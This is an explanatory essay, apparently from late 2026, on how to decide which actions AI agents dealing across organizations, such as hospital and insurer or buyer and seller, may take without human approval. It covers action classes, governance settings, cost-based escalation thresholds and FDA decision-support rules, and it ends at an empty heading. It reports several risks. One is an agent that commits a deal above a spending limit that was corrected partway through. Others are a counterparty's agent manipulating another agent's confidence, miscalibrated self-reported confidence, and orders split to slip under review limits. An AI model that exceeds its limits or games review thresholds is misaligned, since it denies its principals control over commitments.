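# Which actions two organizations' AI agents may take without human approval

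## Two agents, two organizations, and the kinds of action they take

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans, takes actions through tools and reacts to the results. Most agents work inside one organization, where they write code or sort documents. Some now deal with other organizations, a few of which have their own agents. A hospital's agent might ask an insurer's agent to approve a scan, or a buyer's agent might order servers from a seller's agent. Someone has to decide in advance which steps the two agents may take without a person's approval.

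*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as running in a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, and the result goes back to the model to inform the next plan. The same software can include a checkpoint, where the loop stops until a person approves. Checkpoints are easy to add but harder to place well, and two invented cases show why.

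### A scan and an order for servers

A physician orders an MRI scan for a patient whose back has hurt for two months. The hospital's agent reads the order and asks the insurer's agent whether the scan needs prior authorization, meaning that the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. The insurer's agent replies that it does and lists the records the insurer wants. A billing clerk could check that answer, though little depends on it yet.

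Next the hospital's agent searches the patient's file and picks out the visit notes. The hospital might want a nurse to review them before they are sent, because they may mention things the insurer shouldn't see and can't be recalled afterward. The agent then drafts the request, including a sentence on why the scan is necessary. That sentence is a clinical statement in the physician's name, so the hospital could require the physician to sign it.

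One note from the physical therapist is missing. The insurer's agent keeps the request open until Wednesday noon, and the hospital's agent holds a scanner slot until then. A scheduler could confirm the slot, but it lapses if no one acts. When the note arrives, the insurer's agent compares the file with the insurer's criteria. If the file meets them, the agent can approve the request at once or pass the case to a nurse reviewer. If it doesn't, the agent can refuse, or the insurer can require that one of its physicians decide. A refusal would affect the patient, who has no agent in the exchange and may not know about it.

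The server case follows an example from Reid and colleagues, with a few details added. A company gives its purchasing agent a $20,000 limit and sends it into an online marketplace, where it reads catalogs and asks several sellers' agents for prices. It sends one of them the technical requirements, which a manager could check beforehand for hints about the company's plans. The two agents trade offers on quantity, price and delivery for several days. A purchasing officer could approve every offer, or only those above some sum. The seller's agent reserves a dozen servers until Friday, a step the seller's sales desk might want to approve, and then the buyer's agent accepts the offer.

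In Reid and colleagues' version, the buyer's manager notices halfway through that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent read its limit only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the corrected figure. Since the deal also binds another company, the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask for confirmation just before it commits, or that the marketplace could provide a cooling-off period in which a person can still cancel.

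A human is *in the loop* if a person must approve an action before it takes effect, and *on the loop* if the action proceeds without approval but a person watches and can stop or undo it. *Escalation* means that an agent hands a decision to a person. The *threshold* is the limit, set by confidence, money or kind of action, beyond which an agent must escalate. The $20,000 limit is a threshold, and so is a rule that the insurer's agent may never refuse a scan. An agent's *principal* is the person or organization it acts for, and the *counterparty* is the other organization in the dealing, or that organization's agent.

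A human on the loop is less useful across an organizational boundary than inside one. A supervisor who spots a wrong entry in the company's own database can restore the old one, but if the supervisor spots a wrong order after the seller has shipped, they can only ask the seller to reverse it. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility. Undoing the action depends on the counterparty's goodwill, a dispute clause or a court, all of which work at human speed and are slower than the agents.

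### Seven classes of action

We can sort the steps in both cases by how far each can be undone, and by whom. A *commitment* is an action that the counterparty may rely on and that one side cannot withdraw alone. A *clearance period* is a delay before an agreement takes effect, during which either side can cancel.

| Class of action | Hospital and insurer | Buyer and seller | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
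| Reading or asking | Asking whether the scan needs prior authorization | Reading a catalog, asking for a price | There is nothing to undo |
| Exchanging records | Sending the visit notes | Sending the technical requirements | Nobody, since the counterparty has a copy |
| Proposing | Submitting the request | Making an offer | The sender, until the counterparty accepts |
| Placing a hold that lapses | Keeping the request open and a scanner slot free until Wednesday noon | Setting servers aside until Friday | The hold ends by itself |
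| Committing with a clearance period | An approval that takes effect next morning unless either side cancels | An order that either side can cancel for 24 hours | Either side, until the period ends |
| Committing irreversibly | An approval on which the hospital performs the scan at once | An order that the seller ships at once | Neither side alone |
| Refusing something to a third person | Denying payment for the patient's scan | Rejecting a warranty claim for a server on which the buyer's own customer depends | The organization that refused, often after an appeal and too late |

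The actions are listed roughly from harmless to grave, with the exception of sending records. It appears near the top but is as final as shipping goods, because the sending organization has no control over what the receiving agent does with the data. Reid and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the agent handles only placeholders, such as a tag for a date of birth, while separate software fills in the real values, and only for the fields that this recipient may see. With something like that in place, routine records can be sent without human approval, and the threshold applies to anything outside the permitted fields.

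An agent with permission to make offers can, in practice, commit to any of them, because an automated counterparty may accept within seconds, without the time for second thoughts that an offer between two people allows. The buyer can avoid this by marking offers as subject to confirmation, provided that both sides understand the phrase the same way. Reid and colleagues warn that they may not, since a field labeled "authorised" can mean different things in the sender's and receiver's systems, even when both use the same message format. They recommend that the organizations agree on the meaning of phrases like "place order", and that both agents issue a structured statement of the terms before either one commits.

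A hold places a small burden on the seller. While a dozen servers are on hold, the seller cannot sell them to anyone else, and an agent that places holds with five sellers at once ties up sixty servers to buy twelve. A cap on the number and length of holds solves most of this problem without human approval.

A clearance period moves the person from in the loop, approving each action, to on the loop, able to stop an action before it becomes final. It protects only if someone reviews the deal during the delay and nobody acts on it before the delay ends. A 24-hour window doesn't help if the seller's warehouse loads the truck in the first hour, and an overnight window is too long for a patient who needs a scan that night.

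Refusals need a class of their own because they fit the scale badly. A refusal delays care for a patient who has no part in the agents' exchange, and both agents may have closed the file. Yet on paper it is the easiest action in the table to reverse, because the insurer can approve the scan the next day. A threshold based only on money or reversibility would therefore let agents refuse requests without human approval. Optum, which sells review software to insurers, automates approvals and has ruled out automating denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Optum rolls out AI-powered prior authorization tools for payers, providers*.

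### Three governance settings

Whether two organizations can agree on any of these lines depends on the rules that already bind them. Reid and colleagues wrote their study at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body. Australia's AI Safety Institute released it on August 10, 2026 (Solomon, 2026, *When AI agents interact*). They sort deployments into three settings, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

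Under *singular governance*, one organization governs every agent. An insurer that runs its own chain of claims agents can set each agent's permissions, read every log and shut the whole chain down. Its agents still make mistakes together, but the insurer can correct them without anyone else's consent.

Under *federated governance*, several organizations put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. Contracts set out how participants must configure their agents, who bears a loss and how they settle disputes. The framework also has technical parts, such as common message formats, identity checks and shared logs. The participants may write the rules themselves, or a marketplace may set them as a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems,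 because both countries follow a framework from the International Civil Aviation Organization. The participants' interests still conflict under shared rules, since the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one, and neither can inspect the other's agent.

In *open environments* there are no common rules. An organization may not know whom the agent it meets represents, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all. Reid and colleagues advise the organization to treat every counterparty as possibly hostile, and either to limit its own agent to a narrow set of harmless actions or to join voluntary standards that let agents verify one another. Hospitals have begun to face this problem with patients' agents. In *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026), Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, describes the choice as blocking those agents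 or building one's own. The booking company Zocdoc has instead invited them in, which its chief executive called a "contrarian move" in a wary industry when speaking to Hughes for *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (2026). A company that admits outside agents on stated terms it can enforce moves the interaction from the open setting toward the federated one.

An organization can also change settings without deciding to. Suppose a seller builds an agent to chat with human buyers and treats it as an internal system. If one of the buyers then has an agent chat on their behalf, the seller is dealing with software that somebody else governs. Reid and colleagues caution against this misclassification.

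Thresholds between organizations apply mostly to the federated setting, where the two sides usually have a contract already, as a hospital and an insurer do, or a company and its regular supplier. The contract can state which message counts as an order, how long either side has to cancel, and which decisions a person must make. Inside a single organization, setting thresholds is ordinary delegation, and the organization can reverse many of its errors on its own authority. In the open setting, neither side has a partner with whom to agree on a clearance period or a joint test, so each has to set a tight limit by itself.

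### How far such dealings have got

As of December 2026, organizations exchange data automatically on a large scale. Agents acting for one side of a purchase negotiate the deal and sometimes close it. Public evidence suggests that two organizations' language-model agents still rarely settle a matter with each other.

The health care figures cover only reading or asking for information. In August 2026 the medical records company Epic began to show physicians, as they order a procedure, whether the patient's insurer requires authorization. Three insurers supplied the data at launch and 16 more were testing the system, according to Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost*. The first four health systems to use it query the insurers through a standard interface, Coverage Requirements Discovery, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Four health systems, including Ochsner and Denver Health,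 go live*. At launch the tool did not assemble the medical evidence or submit the request, and its answers are only as accurate as the lists the insurers maintain.

Other programs go further. *Humana and athenahealth Expand Nationwide FHIR-Based Electronic Prior Authorization Across 180,000 Clinicians* (Pennic, 2026) reported that the insurer Humana and the records company athenahealth extended electronic prior authorization to more than 180,000 clinicians in November, with over 70% of authorizations resolved "touch-free", or without manual work. That percentage does not distinguish between requests resolved by language models and those resolved by fixed rules, which can handle structured requests just as well. In Massachusetts, an insurer and a hospital system are jointly automating authorization through an outside vendor, as *Blue Cross MA and Tufts Medicine Partner with Humata Health and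 NEHEN* (Pennic, 2026) described in October. This arrangement fits the federated setting well.

The closest match to the scan example is a pilot by Humana and Ochsner, a Louisiana hospital system, that uses AI to automate most of the request process. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported on it on December 4 in *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot*. Humana is already talking with other hospital systems. Automating the request is different from automating the insurer's decision. Becker's Payer Issues reported earlier in the year that most insurers using Optum's tool have started by having software organize the file and a human reviewer decide.

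Agents have more freedom in purchasing, though usually only one side uses them. They already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes companies still working out how much authority to give them. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate within set parameters, but Reid and colleagues note that the suppliers are human. Vladimir Keil, chief executive of the startup Lio, says that at first a person confirms its agent's proposal in every round (relayed by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*). He says clients then widen the agent's authority from thousands of dollars to tens or hundreds of thousands, while specialists stay involved in the largest contracts. Keil also argues that even an imperfect agent carries almost no risk on purchases below $50,000, because companies did not negotiate those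 at all before. That argument holds for an agent that only proposes terms, since a clumsy offer does little harm, but not for one that can also accept them, which could agree to something worse than the list price.

Automated dealing between organizations is not new. Advertising exchanges clear automated bids in milliseconds, and a battery in South Australia bids into the electricity market, but these systems choose among a few permitted moves and do not run on language models. There is little evidence about language-model agents. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination among several agents was rare even within one organization. Their finding covers only a selection of firms and may already be dated, because the field changes by the month. In September the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* still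 placed complex interactions between different actors' agents in the near future. In late November, Russia's first cross-border deal concluded by two AI agents, one Russian and one Indian, was announced at a conference in Russia, according to Осипов (2026), in *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку*. The fact that a single deal was announced from the stage suggests that such deals are not yet routine.

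## How to calculate when an agent should ask a human

Asking a person takes a little time every time, while acting alone does a lot of harm when the agent is wrong. The calculation is simplest when the same organization loses the time and suffers the harm.

### The rule for a single agent

Suppose the hospital's agent has drafted the request for the MRI scan. Let p be the probability that the draft is right, L the loss if a wrong draft goes out, and c the cost of having a nurse review it. Assume for now that the nurse finds every mistake. If the agent sends the draft alone, the hospital loses L in a share 1 − p of cases, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. If the agent asks, the hospital pays c every time. Acting alone is cheaper when (1 − p) × L is less than c, which rearranges to

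p > 1 − c / L

Suppose a review costs $12 and a wrong request costs $480, mostly for a scanner slot that goes unused. Then c / L is 0.025 and the threshold is 97.5%. If a draft is 99% likely to be right, sending it has an expected loss of $4.80, which is less than the cost of a review, so the agent should send it. At 95% the expected loss is $24, so the agent should ask. At the threshold, the nurse reads an average of forty drafts to find one mistake, and those reviews cost $480, the same as the mistake.

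Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be measured in time instead of dollars. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking saves time once the error rate exceeds 4.5%.

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, worked on machines that read printed characters and could "reject" a character, which meant passing it on for a rescan or manual inspection instead of deciding what it was. Chow derived the best rule for rejecting in 1957 and worked out its consequences in a 1970 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The machine should reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading is below 1 − t. If correct readings have zero cost, t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error, which is again c /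 L.

Chow also showed that the error rate cannot exceed t. With a threshold of 97.5%, at most 2.5% of the drafts the agent sends on its own are wrong, and usually far fewer, since most of them are well above the threshold. Handing over more cases has diminishing returns, because the first cases a machine hands over are those it is most likely to get wrong. After that, avoiding each further error requires more and more unnecessary handovers.

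To follow the rule, the agent only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. Here, the agent would make the same decision at 98% as at 99.9%, so it doesn't need to tell them apart.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the rule to language-model agents. In its model, an agent makes a yes-or-no prediction, estimates its chance of being right, and then either acts on the prediction or escalates. An agent is perfectly *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The paper's first theorem shows that, for such an agent, 1 − c / L is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost. The proof applies the comparison above to each case. Review has the lower expected cost below this threshold and acting has the lower expected cost above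 it, so any other threshold puts some cases on the wrong side.

The theorem assumes that both costs are known and fixed, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge as a limitation. A hospital knows what a nurse's time costs but can only guess at the average loss from a wrong request. Even a guess that is off by a factor of two gives a usable threshold, because the threshold changes slowly as the loss changes. The right threshold is 98.75% if the true loss is $960 and 95% if it is $240.

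### Turning the threshold into a money limit

Many organizations would rather not rely on what an agent reports about its own confidence. If they have measured how often it errs, they can solve the same inequality for the loss:

L < c / (1 − p)

If an agent makes errors 1% of the time and a human review costs $12, acting without review is cheaper on average when an error would cost less than $1,200. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises that limit to $12,000.

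The limit applies to the loss from a mistake, which is rarely the same as the price of the order. If the buyer's agent orders the wrong servers and the seller takes them back for a 20% fee, a $1,200 loss corresponds to a $6,000 order. At a 1% error rate, the company that gave its purchasing agent a $20,000 limit was in effect assuming that a bad order would cost it no more than 6% of the price. That assumption may hold for standard servers with a return policy, but not for custom-built ones.

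A single error rate can also hide large differences between types of orders. An agent that errs on 1% of all orders might err on 0.2% of repeat orders and 5% of orders from new suppliers. The calculation then gives a loss limit of $6,000 for repeat orders and only $240 for orders from new suppliers. If a company sets one limit of $1,200, it checks too many repeat orders and too few orders from new suppliers.

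### Cancelling, waiting and imperfect reviewers

A clearance period reduces the loss from a mistake. Suppose a wrong server order costs $480 if it stands, and the buyer has 24 hours to cancel it. The purchasing desk catches five out of six wrong orders in that time, and each cancellation saves 60% of the loss, so cancelling recovers half the loss on average. If r is the average share recovered, the formula should use (1 − r) × L as the loss. Here that is $240, which lowers the threshold to 95%.

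This share has to be net of the cost of cancelling. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), a paper on automated planning, similarly counts an action as reversible within a budget k only if the planner can undo its outcomes at a cost of at most k. Watching the orders also costs money. At an error rate of 1%, the chance to cancel saves the buyer $2.40 per order, so watching isn't worthwhile if it costs more than that per order.

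An estimate of r can easily be too high if it is based on the command rather than its effects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that cancelling a tool call does not remove data someone has already copied, so r is close to zero for the hospital's visit notes. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility and warns that even actions that can be compensated for may do serious harm first.

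Waiting makes asking more expensive. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates the cost of a question as a fee for the answer plus the expected wait multiplied by a price per period of waiting. If the nurse gets to the request after three hours on average and each hour costs the hospital $8, asking costs $36 instead of $12, and the threshold falls to 92.5%. In an emergency, the delay alone can cost more than a mistake, which puts the threshold below zero, so the agent should act however unsure it is.

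An unsure agent can also look for more information itself. In the scan case, it could query the physical therapist's system for the missing note before asking the nurse. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that, for a single task held up by one missing fact, an optimal agent searches until a set number of attempts have failed and then asks. It may keep searching while it waits for the answer. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a similar middle option for physicians, who do nothing below one probability of disease, treat above a higher one, and order a test in between.

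*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent weigh the expected gain from an answer against the effort it requires of the user. A question has no value if every possible answer leads to the same action. Across four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned baselines. For the hospital, this suggests that a precise question ("is this the note from the second visit?") is often a better use of the nurse's time than a request to approve the whole file.

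So far the nurse has caught every mistake. Real reviewers miss some, and the *catch rate* d is the share of an agent's errors that a reviewer notices and corrects. Asking now costs the review plus the errors that slip past it, or c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. The agent should act alone if that exceeds (1 − p) × L, which gives

p > 1 − c / (d × L)

With a reviewer who catches half the errors, a $12 review and a $480 loss, the threshold is 95%.

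This threshold is the same as the one for the order that the buyer can cancel, but for a different reason. If an action is 95% likely to be right, the buyer's expected loss with the clearance period is $12. With the weak reviewer, the hospital's expected loss is $24 if the agent sends the request without asking. If the agent asks, the hospital pays $12 for the review and can expect to lose another $12 on errors the nurse misses, so the total is still $24. With a perfect nurse, asking would cost only $12. The agent's draft is as risky as before, and the threshold is lower only because the $12 review catches fewer errors.

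If a reviewer catches 2.5% of errors or fewer, the threshold falls to zero and, under the formula, the agent never asks, even if half its drafts are wrong. This result doesn't justify automating the task, because the formula only shows which of two options is cheaper, and both may be bad. If both are, the hospital should find a better reviewer, reduce the loss, or keep the agent off the task.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a similar formula for software that reads invoices and bank statements. It assumes a fixed probability that a document is still wrong after review, including from errors the reviewer introduced. Review is worthwhile only if p is below 1 minus that probability minus c / L. If that probability is 1%, the threshold falls from 97.5% to 96.5%.

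The catch rate also varies with the case. A nurse can see that a note is missing but may be unable to tell that the physical therapist recorded the wrong leg. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) therefore argues that organizations with limited review time should rank cases by what a reviewer could fix, as well as by how likely and how serious an error is. The paper's benchmark only partly supports this. When reviewers could check a fifth of the answers, ranking by risk alone did about as well on one of the two measures, and the proposed ranking's advantage on the other depends on assumptions about which errors reviewers can correct.

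Reviewers' time is limited too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the agent escalates more, so each extra question lowers d for all the others. Lonkar handles the limit by capping the share of cases that go to review. Under such a cap, the cost of a question includes both the nurse's wage and the benefit of the other case the nurse could have checked.

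The terms combine into one formula, if we assume that cancelling recovers the same share of the loss whether or not a person approved the action:

p > 1 − (c + cost of delay) / (d × (1 − r) × L)

| Situation | Cost of asking | Loss that asking can prevent | Threshold | Expected cost at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer, no delay, no cancelling | $12 | $480 | 97.5% | $12 |
| Cancelling recovers half the loss | $12 | $240 | 95% | $12 |
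| The reviewer catches half the errors | $12 | $240 | 95% | $24 |
| Waiting for the reviewer costs $24 | $36 | $480 | 92.5% | $36 |
| All three together | $36 | $120 | 70% | $72 |

In the last row, the agent may act alone even when it has a 30% chance of being wrong. Each adjustment looks modest by itself, but together they allow a risk that few hospitals would accept. The warning sign is the rising cost in the last column. Delay and a weak reviewer lower the threshold by raising the cost of the whole arrangement, while a clearance period lowers it without raising the cost.

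### When the agent misjudges its own confidence

All these thresholds assume that an agent that reports 97% confidence is right 97% of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's second theorem shows that if an agent's reported confidence is off by a constant amount, its expected cost rises with that amount, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

If the hospital's agent overstates its confidence by two percentage points, it sends drafts whose true chance of being right is as low as 95.5%. A draft at that level has an expected loss of $21.60, which a $12 review would have prevented, so the hospital wastes $9.60. If the agent instead understates its confidence by two points, the nurse reviews drafts whose true chance is as high as 99.5%. A draft at that level has an expected loss of $2.40 without a review, so the $12 review also wastes $9.60. A larger bias in either direction leads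 to the wrong choice on more drafts, and each added draft wastes more than the one before.

The total costs of overconfidence and underconfidence depend on where the cases lie, so the theorem does not imply that they are equal. A good agent may have hundreds of drafts between 97.5% and 99.5% and only a handful just below 97.5%. Underconfidence would then waste more money overall, but it would look prudent because it wastes nurses' hours instead of causing accidents.

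An organization can subtract the bias if it is known and constant. But DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the bias differs between models, and even between tasks for the same model. The abstract of *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes. The hospital could likewise check the agent's confidence separately for MRI requests and drug requests, and set a threshold for each.

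The wording of the prompt can also distort the model's stated confidence. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested four AI code reviewers with two prompts, one that treated errors as equally serious and one that treated a certain error as very serious. Ordinary code then applied the same strict threshold to the probabilities from both. For all four reviewers, the probabilities from the first prompt led to lower losses. It therefore seems better to ask the model only how likely it is to be right and have conventional software compare the answer with the threshold. However, even the better probabilities let through at most 2.25% of the code at that threshold, so the experiment doesn't provide a working approval policy.

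### Losses that an average misses

Expected cost is a good guide when an organization makes many similar decisions, can estimate the losses, and can absorb them. Agents from two organizations will sometimes face decisions that don't meet all three conditions.

The formula is hard to apply when mistakes are rare but catastrophic. Suppose a review costs $12 and a mistake would cost $1.2 million, perhaps because an order commits the company to a data center. Under the formula, the agent may act alone if it errs less than once in 100,000 times, but nobody can know that it does. Lonkar calculates that a tester needs about 2,995 independent cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. By the same calculation, a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases, and a company that buys a data center every few years will never have that many. Cases that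 resemble one another, such as invoices from the same supplier, provide even less evidence.

Even a correct estimate is not enough to decide whether the agent should ask, because the formula treats a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1.2 million as equal to a certain loss of $12. That is reasonable for a large company, but not for a small clinic that would go bankrupt, which would then have no later decisions over which to average the loss.

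Averages can also conceal failures on a critical item. Lonkar proves that no choice of weights for averaging the scores can rule this out. For example, an agent that fills in twenty fields of an order, always getting the amount wrong and the other nineteen right, scores 95%. Another agent that gets each field right nine times in ten scores 90% and looks worse. Lonkar therefore recommends separate gates, which let the software work without review only if the error rate for each critical item is demonstrably below that item's limit, whatever the overall score.

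L is harder to set when the harm has no market price, as when the insurer's agent wrongly refuses a scan and a tumor goes unnoticed for three months. The formula can use a ratio instead of a price, and medicine has worked with such ratios for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic model, in which a physician should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + benefit / harm). The paper's own version adds a weight for how much the patient minds the harm.

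One application is blood thinners, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of new clots. A patient who minds a bleed as much as a clot should take the drug if the risk of a new clot is above 2.5%, which is 2% divided by 0.8. A patient who minds a bleed twice as much as a clot should take it only if the risk is above 5%, even though the medical facts are the same.

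A harm with no price can enter the calculation if someone entitled to do so supplies the ratio. The patient can do this in a consultation but isn't there when two agents settle a request, and the organization that sets the ratio may count only its own losses. For example, an insurer might set the cost of a wrong refusal at what it spends on handling an appeal, which would give a precise threshold that leaves out the harm to the patient.

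The formula can also fail when small actions add up. A $12 review is never worthwhile for an order that could lose the buyer at most $10, so the agent may place any number of these orders. This is acceptable if the agent's mistakes are independent, because 10,000 orders at a 1% error rate lose about $1,000, while reviewing them all would cost $120,000. But if the agent has misread a price list, all 10,000 orders are wrong and the buyer loses $100,000. A large order can also escape review if it is split into smaller ones, such as twenty $1,000 orders under a $1,200 limit.

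Errors can also compound. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose harm per action grows with the share of its work that nobody reviews, because unreviewed actions build on earlier unreviewed mistakes. If the harm per action starts at 80% of the cost of a review, the agent should do everything alone when errors don't spread, but only 8% of its actions alone at the rate of spread the paper assumes. That rate is not measured, but the example shows how much the answer can change when actions depend on each other. A simple remedy is to apply the formula to everything the agent could get wrong before a person next checks its work, and to set a limit on that total.

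### Fixed prohibitions and the cost of waiting

Because of these failures, some designs put fixed rules around the calculation. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that checks each action against a list of prohibitions, then against a list of permitted low-risk actions, and sends any action on neither list to a person. If the organization prohibits irreversible actions, the agent cannot take them however confident it is, whereas a pure expected-cost rule could allow them when confidence is high.

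The main argument for such prohibitions is that they work without the error rate that the formula requires. Where nobody can establish that rate, a threshold of 99.999% has no evidence behind it, and an agent's report that it meets the threshold doesn't provide any. Prohibitions are also harder for a counterparty to get around. A seller's agent can send arguments that make the buyer's agent more confident, but those arguments don't affect a rule that separate software enforces. Finally, a prohibition is easy to write into a contract, and compliance is easy to check afterward.

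But prohibiting an agent from acting without approval can mean waiting, and waiting can hurt people. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that physicians may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, withholding treatment does more harm to a severely ill patient than to a less ill one, so the same evidence can justify treating one and not the other. A rule that no agent may approve a scan without a nurse applies however ill the patient is. If no nurse is on duty at night, a patient with a compressed spinal cord has to wait until the office opens.

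Defenders of expected cost can add that a prohibition costs money even if nobody records the amount. Suppose a company requires approval for every order although its agent errs only once in 1,000 times. At $12 per review, the rule makes sense only if a mistake costs at least $12,000. If the managers don't believe it does, they are overpaying for safety. *Rational decision making in medicine* argues that expected utility, the general theory behind such calculations, is the only known theory of choice that meets every mathematical axiom of rationality. But the axioms assume that the decision maker has probabilities and values to put in. They offer little help when both are missing, which is when the case for prohibitions is strongest.

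Prohibitions also use up the human attention they rely on. When people get too many approval prompts, they begin to click "approve" by reflex, a problem that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* calls approval fatigue. If a company sends every $50 cable order to a manager, the manager may have stopped reading the requests by the time the data center needs approval.

The choice between a prohibition and a calculated threshold should depend on how much is known about the error rate and what happens while the agent waits. For the data center, the error rate is unknowable and the purchase can wait until Monday, so a prohibition does little harm. For routine scan requests, the hospital can measure the errors and delay does harm, so a calculated threshold is better. Urgent scans are harder because a wrong decision and a late one can both injure the patient. For these, a rule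 requiring the agent to ask a human must also specify who will answer, by what time, and what the agent does if nobody replies.

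## Clinical decision support: when software may act without a clinician

Hospitals used software that warns of drug interactions or suggests treatments long before AI agents existed, so regulators have already had to decide how much it may do by itself. The limits they set depend on the type of decision, its urgency, and whether a clinician can check the reasons behind a recommendation, but seldom on how likely the software is to be right.

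### The four criteria in US law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software meant to help diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that only advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four criteria that software must meet to be excluded.

Under the first criterion, the software must not analyze medical images or the signals from lab instruments and sensors. Software that measures a nodule on an MRI scan is therefore a device, while software that works from the radiologist's written report can avoid being classified as one. The second criterion limits the software to sources such as clinical guidelines and to the kind of medical information that clinicians discuss with each other or with patients. That information includes a single glucose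 result from a lab but not the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor.

The third criterion is that the software supports or advises a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment. A ranked list of treatments for a professional meets this criterion, but software that advises patients or their caregivers is a device. The FDA defines a professional as an individual with a license, registration or certification, which rules out AI agents, so a treatment recommendation that goes straight from one agent to another can't qualify for the exclusion. Software that only handles payment may not be a medical device even without the exclusion.

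The fourth criterion, which matters most for thresholds, is that the professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently rather than rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers identify the data the software uses, describe in plain language how they built and validated it, and show what is known and unknown about the particular patient. A summary of the method is enough, and the agency includes machine learning in its list of possible methods, so the criterion does not rule out language models.

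Suppose the hospital's software recommends an MRI scan for the patient with back pain. It could show the physician the guideline it applied, the matching findings in the visit notes, and a warning that the physical therapist's note is missing. A recommendation marked only "97% confident" would fail the criterion, because the physician couldn't tell what it was based on. The criterion concerns what the software is designed to make possible, so meeting it doesn't guarantee a real check. A busy physician may still accept the recommendation without reading the explanation.

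### What changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a clinician a single recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. The 2026 version drops that language, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out. A "specific" output or directive still fails the third criterion, but if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules. FDA Law Blog finds the change a bit confusing, with some reason, because the FDA does not state that the law excludes such software.

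In an example close to the scan case, the FDA tolerates software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as referral to a spine surgeon, if a clinician reviews the recommendation. It does not tolerate the same software for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need treatment at once. In another example, it tolerates software that predicts future cardiovascular events, but not software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

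In 2022 the FDA treated time-critical use as a reason to fail the third criterion, but the revision deals with it under the fourth. The FDA explains that a clinician who must decide quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. This is compatible with the cost formula, even though the formula treats a high cost of delay as a reason to let the agent act alone. If nobody has time to check the software during an emergency, someone has to test it more thoroughly beforehand, and device regulation is a way to require that.

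The FDA illustrates "clinically appropriate" with examples instead of defining it. In one example, software may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but the agency gives no numerical threshold for that phrase. It is also unclear whether the developer makes this judgment in advance for a whole group of patients or the software makes it for each one. The FDA also sets no cutoff in hours for time-critical decisions. It treats a prediction for the next 24 hours as too urgent but not one for the next 90 days, so the status of a scan that a patient needs within a week is unclear.

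The law firm Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift in the revised guidance (*5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*, 2026). Still, the FDA's tolerance for single recommendations matters for agents, because a person has to choose from a list of options but can accept a single recommendation with a click, which a hospital may be tempted to automate.

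The four criteria determine only whether the FDA regulates clinical decision support software as a device. They don't give software permission to act without a clinician. Software that meets all four leaves the decision to a clinician by definition, so a hospital that let it order scans by itself would be using it outside the exclusion. Software that fails a criterion isn't banned, but its maker has to comply with the rules for devices, which can include FDA review before sale.

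### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

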